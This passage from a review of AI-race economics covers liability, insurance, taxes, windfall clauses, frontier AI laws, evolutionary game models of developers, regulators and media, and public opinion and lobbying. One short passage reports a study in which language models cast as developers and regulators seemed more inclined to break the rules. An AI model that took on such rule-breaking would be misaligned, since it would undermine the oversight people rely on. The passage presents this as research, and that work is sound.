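That may still help if the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If ten such accidents happened for every trillion-dollar disaster, an extra \$100 billion in damages for each accident would cover the expected harm, and the developer in the example could afford at least the first payment. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and developers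 would have more reason to hide their accidents.

### What insurance can repair

Insurance can get around the limit that a developer's assets place on liability, because the insurer collects its premium before anything goes wrong. If the insurer covered the whole \$1 trillion and could observe the developer's speed, it would charge about \$10 billion more for going fast. The developer would then slow down, because it gains only \$3 billion from speed.

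No developer would buy this policy voluntarily, because without it going fast costs the developer only \$2 billion in expected damages. A government would therefore have to make the insurance compulsory, and the insurer would have to observe what the developer did. If the premium were the same at any speed, going fast would cost the developer nothing extra, and insurance would make it less careful than liability alone, a problem economists call moral hazard.

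Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs moral hazard against the steps insurers take to prevent losses. They can inspect a developer, adjust its premium, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. They may also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these steps prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. In the past, some insurers have spread better safety practices, while others have set premiums too low in order to win customers or encouraged companies to treat safety as a box-checking exercise.

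Trout sees the most potential in insurance against catastrophes that harm people outside the market. A company loses sales when its faulty product harms buyers, so it already has a reason to take care, but that reason is weaker when the victims are not its customers. Developers may also be overconfident, or expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Insurance could partly correct these problems by putting a price on the risk.

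The article recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophic risks at a few major developers. One specialised insurer would cover all of them, so insurers could not compete by underpricing the risk. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents and have a reason to want them to be careful, which addresses part of the hazard externality. The mandate would also bar developers from using a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, because the developer's own money would still be at risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.

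Private insurers may not want this business. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. An insurer can also be judgment-proof. An insurer with \$300 billion has no financial reason to charge for the part of a \$1 trillion claim that it could never pay. It has no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance can therefore extend liability to larger disasters, but only to those the insurer would survive.

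### Taxes and the incentive to go first

Unlike liability, a tax doesn't require a victim to sue or a court to trace the harm to its cause. Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, so that whoever profits from the activity also bears its full cost. This tax is not enough in a race, because developers also compete for the prize. In the first section's two-developer table, each developer still gained 0.5 from going fast after paying for the danger it imposed on its rival.

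In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint labelled preliminary and incomplete, Qi (2026) gives an example in which two developers improve their systems over time, and whichever releases first gets 70 percent of the market. A system released at time $t$ has quality $1 - e^{-t}$. The harm it causes is the square of the gap between its quality and the maximum of 1, so earlier releases do more harm. Profits lose value at a rate of 10 percent per unit of time.

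A developer whose rival has already released no longer needs to hurry. It does best to wait until time 2.40, when its 30 percent share is worth 0.215. Going first is worth

$$0.7 \times e^{-0.1t}(1 - e^{-t}),$$

which reaches 0.215 at about time 0.38. Neither developer can afford to wait any longer than that, because its rival would then go first. The best release time for society is 2.64.

In Qi's calculation, a tax equal to the harm delays the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78. The tax makes an early release less profitable, but a developer still gets 70 percent of the market instead of 30 percent by releasing just before its rival. Qi estimates that the tax closes 54 percent of the welfare gap between an unregulated race and the social optimum.

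The 54 percent figure is unreliable for two reasons. First, Qi assumes that both developers release at the same early date, but a developer would earn only about 0.15 from half the market that way, compared with 0.215 if it let its rival go first and waited until 2.40. Second, Qi multiplies the tax by each developer's market share, so a developer with half the market pays for only half the harm that the welfare calculation attributes to it. The main conclusion still holds, because charging for all of that harm would move the first release only to about 0.87, which is still much too early.

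A minimum standard works better in this model. If a regulator bans any system with a quality below 0.93, the level reached at time 2.64, neither developer can gain by releasing sooner, and both would release as soon as they were allowed to. But the regulator would have to know the right standard and measure whether a system met it.

Qi also claims that compulsory waiting periods make systems worse, because developers who must freeze a system when they announce it will announce sooner to keep their place in the race. The model's formulas don't support this. A fixed wait reduces the value of every announcement date by the same proportion, so developers would still announce at 0.38 and would release the same system later. Waiting would improve the system only if developers could keep working on it in the meantime.

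### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

The effect of a tax on harm also depends on how likely the developer thinks the harm is. Suppose a system would earn its developer 10 but might cause harm of 100. Society puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, so the expected harm is 20 and society would prefer that the developer not release the system. The developer puts the chance at 5 percent. If the tax equals whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay only 5 and releases the system.

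A regulator that knew the developer's estimate could raise the tax to 400, which would make the developer expect to pay 20. But another developer might share society's estimate and have a system worth 50, which society would want it to release. That developer would expect to pay 80 under a tax of 400, so it would hold the system back. The regulator can't choose the right tax without knowing which kind of developer it faces, and developers have no reason to tell it.

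Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected harm have a similar problem. If a regulator based such a tax on its own estimate and collected it before release, the developer's view of the accident would no longer matter. But a developer can also test a system on a small group of users first, and how much it values a test depends on the results it expects. An optimistic developer expects good results and a low tax afterwards, so it may test more or less than society would want.

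The proposed solution is for the regulator to decide directly. It first either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to approve the system or have it withdrawn. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. More than 50 financial regulatory agencies already run trials of this kind for new products.

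Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't show how the policy would work in a race. Like Qi's standard, requiring every developer to get approval would at least prevent any of them from gaining by releasing early. The larger problem is that the test itself must be safe enough to run. Letting a few thousand people use a system can reveal whether it helps fraudsters, but does little to protect against a danger that appears during training or one that even a small release would trigger.

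In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. Combining compulsory tests with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused.

### Sharing the prize

Standards, liability and taxes mostly make it more expensive to develop AI quickly. A windfall clause instead reduces what a developer gains from winning. Under such a clause, developers promise in advance to give good causes a large part of any extraordinary profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong's model.

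The effect depends on the share of the prize that developers pledge, $\tau$, and on how they feel about where the money goes. The paper measures the second with a donation enmity $d$. At $d = 0$, a developer values the donation as much as winning the money itself, and at $d = 1$ the donation is worth no more to it than a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between developers by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

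In the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. If the developers pledge half the prize and $d$ is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.32, even though it gives away half the prize, because the prize is much more likely to survive. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.16. A pledge of 83 percent would make the leader completely safe and raise its payoff to 0.67.

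Developers find the clause most attractive when the race is most dangerous, because they then have the most to gain from safety. A leader that would be fully safe anyway has no reason to sign. In the example, if $d$ were above 0.8, a leader would also refuse a pledge large enough to guarantee full safety, because it would care too little about the good causes to accept the loss of profit.

The effect of a compulsory windfall tax also depends on where the money goes. If developers placed no value on what the government did with the revenue, $d$ would be 1 and a tax at any rate would leave enmity unchanged, because it would reduce the benefit of winning and the benefit of a rival's safe win in the same proportion. The tax would change how developers race only if the money went to something the losers cared about.

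In the model, the clause takes effect only if every developer signs. No developer therefore has to give up profits while its rivals keep theirs, but a single refusal, perhaps from a foreign developer or a new entrant, would block the agreement. The paper acknowledges that a winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts. It argues that developers would look for credible ways to bind themselves because they have so much to gain. They would still need a court that could enforce their promises.

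### What the statutes require

According to the models, standards should either prevent an unsafe release or make it cost the developer more than the resulting lead is worth. Most recent laws on frontier AI require much less, usually that developers publish documents and report accidents.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest among the Western laws. According to Qi, the Act imposes extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and by ordering it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

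An order to withdraw a model removes a choice from the game, at least in Europe. A fine works like the penalty in the two-developer table. For a developer with \$50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be \$1.5 billion, which would not deter it if a lead of a few months was worth more. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from training a more capable model or releasing it elsewhere first. Qi adds that European standards bodies have struggled to specify what some of the Act's other requirements mean in practice, and a vague standard may delay products without making them safer.

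China requires developers of generative AI services to pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public. Qi calls this the only working system of compulsory approval before release. It controls when a service can reach users, but it doesn't limit how fast a developer advances its research.

American states have chosen to require disclosure. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires them to publish information about their safety practices but not to meet a standard of quality. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Its fines reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. For the developer with \$50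 billion in revenue, \$3 million is about half an hour's sales, and it could avoid the fine by filing the documents, without slowing its development work.

Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, dealt with who checks developers' work. SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would reward caution if the certifiers were strict, but if they competed for customers by being lenient, as some insurers have, it would reduce liability for fast developers too. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not have required developers to hire one. The White House Accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty.

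Disclosure can affect a race by changing what developers know about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers are more willing to stop if their rivals will quickly find out that they have. Safety protocols and incident reports don't show whether a developer has stopped, because a protocol describes what the developer plans to do and an incident report describes something that went wrong.

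## Regulators, users and media as players: evolutionary models

A safety protocol or incident report slows a developer down only if someone reads it and responds. Regulators might investigate, customers might leave, or journalists might tell the public. One family of evolutionary game theory models includes all of these groups as players with choices of their own.

In evolutionary game theory, players tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of working out their best reply. The modeller starts with a population that uses a mix of strategies and calculates what each strategy earns on average against that mix. Strategies that earn more spread, which changes the mix and therefore the earnings. The modeller uses this process to predict how common each strategy becomes in the long run. In most of these models, a player that earns $f$ copies one that earns $f'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(f'-f)})$,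 where $\beta$ measures how strongly earnings affect copying. At $\beta = 0$ the probability is one half whatever the earnings, and at high values players almost always copy the better earner. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) apply this method to a race that takes a safe developer $W$ rounds. Safety costs $c$ in each round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works $s$ times as fast, so it finishes in $W/s$ rounds. In every round, the developers share a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speed. The first to finish the race wins a prize $B$, which developers split if they finish together.

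In each round, an unsafe developer may be found out, and it then earns nothing from the market in that round. It may also suffer a setback, with probability $p_r$, that wipes out everything it has earned.

In one of their examples, safety costs 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round and the prize is 10,000. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to win the prize, an unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of being found out is 50 percent per round. Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe developers get 51 each, which is 50 from half the prize plus 2 from half the market, minus 1 for safety. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, which gives it 150 per round, plus 1.2 from the market. If the chance of a setback is 60 percent, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 151.2, or about 60.5.

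| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 | Safe |

At 60 percent, unsafe development spreads even though developers would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. At 20 percent, in the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and developers earn more from it. At 90 percent, in the compliance zone, safe development spreads without any help.

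Simple formulas give the boundaries when the prize is much larger than the market. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives $s$ times as fast but survives only with probability $1-p_r$, so developers do better if all are safe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

To see which strategy spreads, suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe. Measured in units of half the prize, a safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets $2s$ and $s$, each multiplied by $1-p_r$. Safety is therefore more likely to take over when $1 > 3s(1-p_r)$, or

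$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 78 percent. With five developers in each race, it extends to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race this doesn't protect it, because an unsafe rival's head start in the first round decides who wins the prize. In a very long race, the prize matters less than the profit from each round, and conditional safety works well. If nobody finds out who is unsafe, conditionally safe developers can displace unsafe ones once the chance of a setback exceeds 25 percent, but developers would earn more if they were all unsafe until that chance reaches 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when the chance is between 25 and 50 percent.

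This conclusion depends on measuring welfare only as the developers' average payoff. At a 20 percent risk of a setback, two unsafe developers each get a payoff 10.2 higher than two safe ones. If each setback also harmed the public by more than 51 on the same scale, the gain would disappear, and part of the innovation zone would become a dilemma.

Han and colleagues consider setbacks that hurt the safe rival, and find that they make little difference in a short race. A safe developer that has already lost the prize has only 1.8 left to lose. Developers have much more at stake in the disaster models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh.

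### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Detection hardly affects a short race because a developer that is caught loses at most one round's income from the market. Even losing that income in every later round would not change the result, since the developer could still win the prize. In the example with a 60 percent risk, a fine would have to exceed about 19 per round, nearly five times what the whole market is worth, before safety spread. A reward of the same size for safe developers would also work.

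At a 20 percent risk, the fine would have to exceed about 65. A fine that large would make everyone safe and reduce each developer's payoff from 61.2 to 51, an outcome known in this literature as over-regulation. In a 2021 article on positive and negative incentives, Han and three co-authors found that punishment can hold back useful innovation in this way, while rewards for safe developers avoided the problem in several scenarios. But rewards have to be funded, and a government that didn't know which developers were safe could pay unsafe ones.

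Their 2022 article on voluntary safety commitments proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding pledge and sanctioning only those that break it. In the example, developers would want a pledge at a 60 percent risk, because it would raise their payoff from 30.6 to 51, but would decline one at 20 percent. A regulator would not need to know which zone the race was in. Like the windfall clause, the pledge would have to lapse if a rival refused to sign. It would also leave the public unprotected in races where developers were content to take the risk.

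Developers in these models can meet and copy anyone in the population. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) instead put them in networks where a few have far more connections than the rest. Private and collective interests then conflict less, and a rule that changes the behaviour of the best-connected developers can influence the others. This suggests that a regulator with a small budget should start with the companies that others imitate.

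### Regulators that may not enforce

A sanction has no effect if the regulator doesn't enforce it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. The regulators may be private audit firms that enforce rules for a government and want to keep their costs down. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

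In the basic version, a regulator gets this funding whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement only adds costs, so regulators stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety. Raising the fine doesn't help, however high it goes, because nobody collects it.

Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. A government can reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, or users can refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a reputation for negligence. Suppose that enforcement costs 0.5, punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, the reward for catching one is 2, and adoption brings the regulator 4. If all users are willing to adopt, the regulator's gain from enforcing is:

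| | All developers safe | Half unsafe | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Reward for catching unsafe developers | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Reward, and users who avoid AI if the regulator is negligent | 3.50 | 4.25 | 5.00 |

The reward alone can produce a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators enforce the rules to earn rewards. Developers then become safe, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe developers return. The article also lists as stable a state in which users trust AI, developers are safe and no regulator enforces the rules. Under the article's own payoffs that state is unstable, because any developer could save the cost of safety without being fined.

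Discerning users can end the cycle, because a negligent regulator loses its funding even when all developers are safe. Safe development then persists if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing when all developers are safe, and safe development no longer persists. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, because evaluators need the same scarce experts and computing power as developers. They recommend public investment in evaluation and subsidies for organisations that do it well.

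A market can also get stuck without any safety. If nobody adopts AI, a regulator gains nothing by enforcing the rules, so users have no reason to start trusting it.

In this model, users discipline developers only when unsafe AI harms them on balance. If an unsafe system hurts a user as much as a safe one helps, users who can't judge the regulator adopt AI when more than half of developers are safe. If even an unsafe system benefits them on balance, they adopt AI no matter how many developers are safe. For catastrophic risk, most chatbot users are probably in this second group. Each gets the full benefit of their own use and adds almost nothing to the danger, so even a well-informed user may keep using the system.

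### Users who depend on the media

Users also need a way to find out which developers and regulators are careful. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the government from the model and lets users rely on the media. Users can pay for a good outlet, which investigates developers and is right with probability $q$, or use a bad one for free, which guesses.

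If every user follows the good outlet, a safe developer wins customers with probability $q$ and an unsafe one with probability $1-q$. Safety pays when

$$(2q-1)\,b_c > c_c,$$

where $b_c$ is the value of a customer and $c_c$ is the cost of safety. Suppose a customer is worth 4 and safety costs 1. With an outlet that is right 90 percent of the time, a safe developer expects 2.6 and an unsafe one 0.4. With an outlet that is right 60 percent of the time, they expect 1.4 and 1.6, so safety no longer pays.

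Users must also think the news is worth buying. Suppose a safe system is worth 2 to a user, an unsafe one costs the user 3, and the outlet with 90 percent accuracy costs 0.2. Users then pay for the outlet only if between about 24 and 86 percent of developers are safe. They do better to avoid AI when fewer are safe, and to adopt it without checking when more are. Complete safety therefore can't last, because users would stop paying for the investigations that sustain it. If the outlet cost more than 0.96, nobody would buy it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find high levels of cooperation in their simulations when investigation is accurate and both investigation and safety are cheap. Cooperation collapses when reports are too unreliable or either cost is too high.

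Two real cases illustrate media pressure on AI developers. In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, and Google changed the feature after the answer spread through social media and the press. After an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it. The second case may matter more for a race among developers, because former employees can reveal dangers that customers never see. Neither case shows that bad publicity can slow the development of a more capable model.

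The media have interests too. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, commentators are a fourth population alongside users, developers and regulators. A correct recommendation improves a commentator's reputation by $b_I$, and a wrong one damages it by $c_w$. A commentator that doesn't investigate is wrong with probability $p_w$. If users follow its advice, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than

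$$p_w(b_I + c_w).$$

Suppose that a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, and that a correct recommendation earns 2 while a wrong one loses 1. The commentator will pay up to 1.5 to investigate, but nothing if users ignore the advice. Good reporting therefore depends on users noticing mistakes and caring about them.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators, and from the payoffs, investigating developers seems more robust. If commentators investigate developers, users avoid the unsafe ones, so developers profit from safety whenever a customer is worth more than the cost of safety, even if the regulator does nothing. The regulator has no reason to act, since it receives its income from adoption either way. If commentators investigate regulators instead, users still adopt some unsafe systems, and only the regulator's fine deters developers. The fine must then exceed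 the cost of safety, and the regulator must earn enough from adoption to cover enforcement.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring, so a user who trusts a developer checks its system less often. Users and developers in this model interact repeatedly, whereas users in the earlier models make a single decision to adopt. The paper argues that monitoring must be easy enough for users to keep their trust in line with the developer's conduct, or companies can gradually shift more risk onto them.

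### How people and language models play

Researchers have used language models as players in these games. Balabanova and colleagues gave the four roles to copies of GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. The copies played a single round and chose independently, without communicating. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) used language models as regulators, developers and users. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's performance, developers and regulators seemed more inclined to break the rules, and users tended not to trust them. Alalawi and colleagues predict the opposite when enforcement is cheap. However, a language model that responds to a description of payoffs doesn't necessarily learn by copying more successful players, and it is unclear how closely it resembles a company. The result is therefore weak evidence about either the theory or real developers.

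Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a development race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company. In every round, safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development moved it 1.5. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The larger the winner's share of unsafe choices, the more likely it was to lose everything it had earned in the race, up to a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

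Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Participants | From South Africa | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 69% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 23% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 43% | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group played less safely, but the groups differ in nationality and took part at different times. Once the analysis accounts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference in safety is no longer statistically significant.

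People responded to risk much less than the theory predicts. If players can also match their rival's last move, then in equilibrium everyone plays unsafe when the risk is 10 or 60 percent and safe when it is 90 percent. The evolutionary version fitted the data best when copying other players was close to random. At the best-fitting $\beta$, a player copies someone who earned 50 units more only 62 percent of the time.

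The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rivals. The odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This pattern resembles the conditional strategies in the race model, but the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. They also caution that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

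The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had been safe in the previous round. That result is barely significant, and it is not significant when participants' first choices are excluded. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe conduct provokes more unsafe conduct than that laggards are reckless. It also did not test the hazard externality, because a participant's unsafe choices could never destroy the rival's earnings.

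### Whether a few developers behave like a population

The main objection to all these models is that frontier developers don't resemble a population of imitators. Simulations typically have 100 developers meet at random, run many races and copy those that earn more. The real race is among a handful of companies, and its worst outcome could happen only once. These companies employ people to think about what their rivals will do, and they can negotiate with one another.

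The objection affects the developers' own race only at some levels of risk. In the example with a prize of 10,000, until the chance of a setback reaches about 66 percent, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does, so developers that calculate and developers that copy would make the same choice. Between about 66 and 77 percent, two calculating developers could each develop safely as long as the other did, but copying would still spread unsafe development. Between about 77 and 98 percent, copying favours safety, while two calculating developers that distrusted each other could remain unsafe. The evolutionary model is therefore too pessimistic in the first range and possibly too optimistic in the second.

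A more serious problem is that the models assume players copy strategies according to their average earnings, which include the losses of those that suffered a setback. Before any disaster has happened, developers can see an unsafe rival's gains but no losses. In the example, an unsafe developer that has beaten a safe rival and escaped a setback earns 151 per round, compared with 51 for a developer in a safe race. Real companies that copied visible success could therefore be less careful than the model predicts, even where the true risk was high enough to make safety more profitable.

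The assumption of a population suits some of the other players better. Millions of users imitate one another, and private auditors could be numerous enough to compete and copy each other's methods. But a national regulator is a single organisation, and it answers to a government that may have its own reasons to want the race to continue. It would not become stricter just because strict regulators elsewhere were doing well.

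The models also give developers little choice of pace. A developer in the race of Han and colleagues takes between 67 and 100 rounds, depending on its mixture of safe and unsafe rounds, but it can't stop or go any faster. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between companies, and that companies might move to a country with lighter rules. Han is a co-author of the original race model, the experiment, and the models with regulators and media by Alalawi, Correia da Fonseca, Balabanova and their colleagues, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

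Large companies can also influence the numbers that these models treat as fixed. In the example with discerning users, if a developer persuaded politicians to fund the regulator directly, regardless of enforcement, the regulator would lose its main reason to enforce the rules.

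## Public opinion, elections and lobbying

Politicians who fund a regulator also need votes, so a developer that lobbies them has to compete with public opinion. Public opinion can also affect a developer without an election, when customers leave, employees object or a town refuses to host a data centre.

### What people want and how much they care

Many Americans are uneasy about AI. In a Pew survey of February 2026, 63 percent said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author used an AI agent to find the figures. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*,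 a preprint from May 2026, describes opinion as unsettled. Many people fear for their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, and the answers vary with how a survey frames the question.

Public opinion influences a politician only if it changes votes. Suppose 70 percent of voters want a limit on AI development and 30 percent oppose it. If one in a hundred supporters of the limit would change their vote over the issue, but one in twenty opponents would, then backing the limit gains a politician 0.7 percent of the vote and loses 1.5 percent. A politician seeking votes would therefore oppose the limit, even though most voters want it.

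How highly voters rank AI depends on the question. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written before the midterms, notes that AI didn't appear on Gallup's list of what Americans call the most important problem facing the country. At that time, only 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones, so many disliked it without considering it the country's main problem. Around the same time, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) expected AI to be "background music" that made people more anxious about the economy.

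By November the issue mattered more to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, though a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Unless their candidates also opposed data centres, the issue didn't outweigh party for most of them.

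### Customers and campaigners

Activists sometimes put pressure on a company directly instead of asking for a law, which the economist David Baron calls private politics. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), he models an activist who demands a change and threatens to damage the company's business if it refuses. Roughly, the company gives in when the damage it expects exceeds the cost of the change.

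A boycott works like the penalty in the two-developer table, so it would end the race if it lowered each fast developer's payoff by more than 1. Customers would have to be able to tell which developers are careful, and enough customers would have to give up a product they find useful.

The boycott must also threaten every serious competitor. If activists force only A to be careful, A's payoff is 1, B's is 4, and B keeps going fast. Activists have reason to target the company they can hurt most, probably one with a famous consumer product. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses or to the military could be more dangerous and much harder to boycott.

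The closest thing to a model of activist campaigns in the literature on AI races is the model of Balabanova and colleagues, in which users avoid developers that commentators have judged unsafe. It does not include an activist who picks a target, makes a demand and can call off the campaign if the developer agrees.

### Employees who object or leave

Employees can put pressure on a developer by threatening to stop working for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave \$25 million in 2026 to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation of AI, and planned to give another \$25 million. In June the network helped defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Brockman then canceled the second donation amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI's employees.

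This suggests that staff can change how a developer's leaders spend money on politics. Slowing the developer's research would cost the company far more, so employees would need a stronger threat to achieve that. They would have to be hard to replace, and enough of them would have to be willing to leave. An open letter is a threat only if managers believe its signers would act on it.

Resignations also slow the race only if they remove the employees' skills from it. If a tenth of developer A's researchers join developer B, A slows down and B speeds up, and the overall pace may not change. The employees most likely to resign over safety are presumably those who care most about it, so A could also become less careful after they leave. Race models that treat a developer as a single player with one payoff can't represent these effects.

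### Heading off a law

Companies may restrain themselves to stop the public from demanding a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Citizens have to pay to organise before they can influence policy, and they do so only if the law they would get is worth more to them than the cost. An industry can prevent this by cleaning up just enough that the remaining benefit of a law is smaller than that cost. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies reduced their toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the theory.

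Suppose a safety law for AI would be worth 10 to the public, and organising to get it would take effort worth 4. If developers adopted voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody would organise. If public anger reduced the effort to 1, developers would have to offer measures worth more than 9 to prevent organising. Opinion can therefore make developers more careful even if no law passes. This only works if the threat of a law is credible and the public can see whether the voluntary measures work. If the public can't see this, developers can offer measures that only look valuable.

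In a race, a developer that restrains itself to head off legislation bears the burden and may fall behind, while its rivals also avoid the law. Each developer would therefore prefer that the others restrain themselves. A joint pledge such as the White House Accord of September 2026 could spread the burden, although it isn't clear that the companies signed it to head off legislation.

### Paying for policy

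Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, explain how campaign contributions can shape policy. Their subject is tariffs, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Organised groups tell the government how much they will contribute under each policy it might choose. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

$$G = C + aW,$$

where $C$ is the total of contributions, $W$ is the welfare of the whole population and $a$ is how much the government cares about welfare compared with money. One reason for it to care is that voters who are better off are more likely to re-elect it.

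Suppose a safety law would cost developers 3 and benefit everyone else by 10, raising total welfare by 7. Developers would pay up to 3 to stop it, and the government values the welfare lost by stopping it at $7a$. If nobody else is organised, the law fails when $a$ is less than 3/7, or about 0.43. If some supporters of the law organise and would pay up to 1, it fails only when $a$ is less than about 0.29. Contributions distort policy here because some groups are organised and others are not. If everyone who benefits were organised, they could outbid the developers, and the law would pass even under a government that cared only about money.

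In the one-shot models, developers can also gain from a rule that slows their rivals. In the two-developer table, each would pay up to 1 for a common rule that made both careful. A developer confident of winning the prize might pay to block the rule, and could spend more if the prize were larger. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the huge investments AI requires have already increased the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators.

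Lobbying can also slow AI for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a powerful central regulator would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens. For example, professional associations could ask for a rule requiring a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with their members' work. Such a rule would weaken developers' incentive to race by reducing what they earn from better models, but it wouldn't make the models safer.

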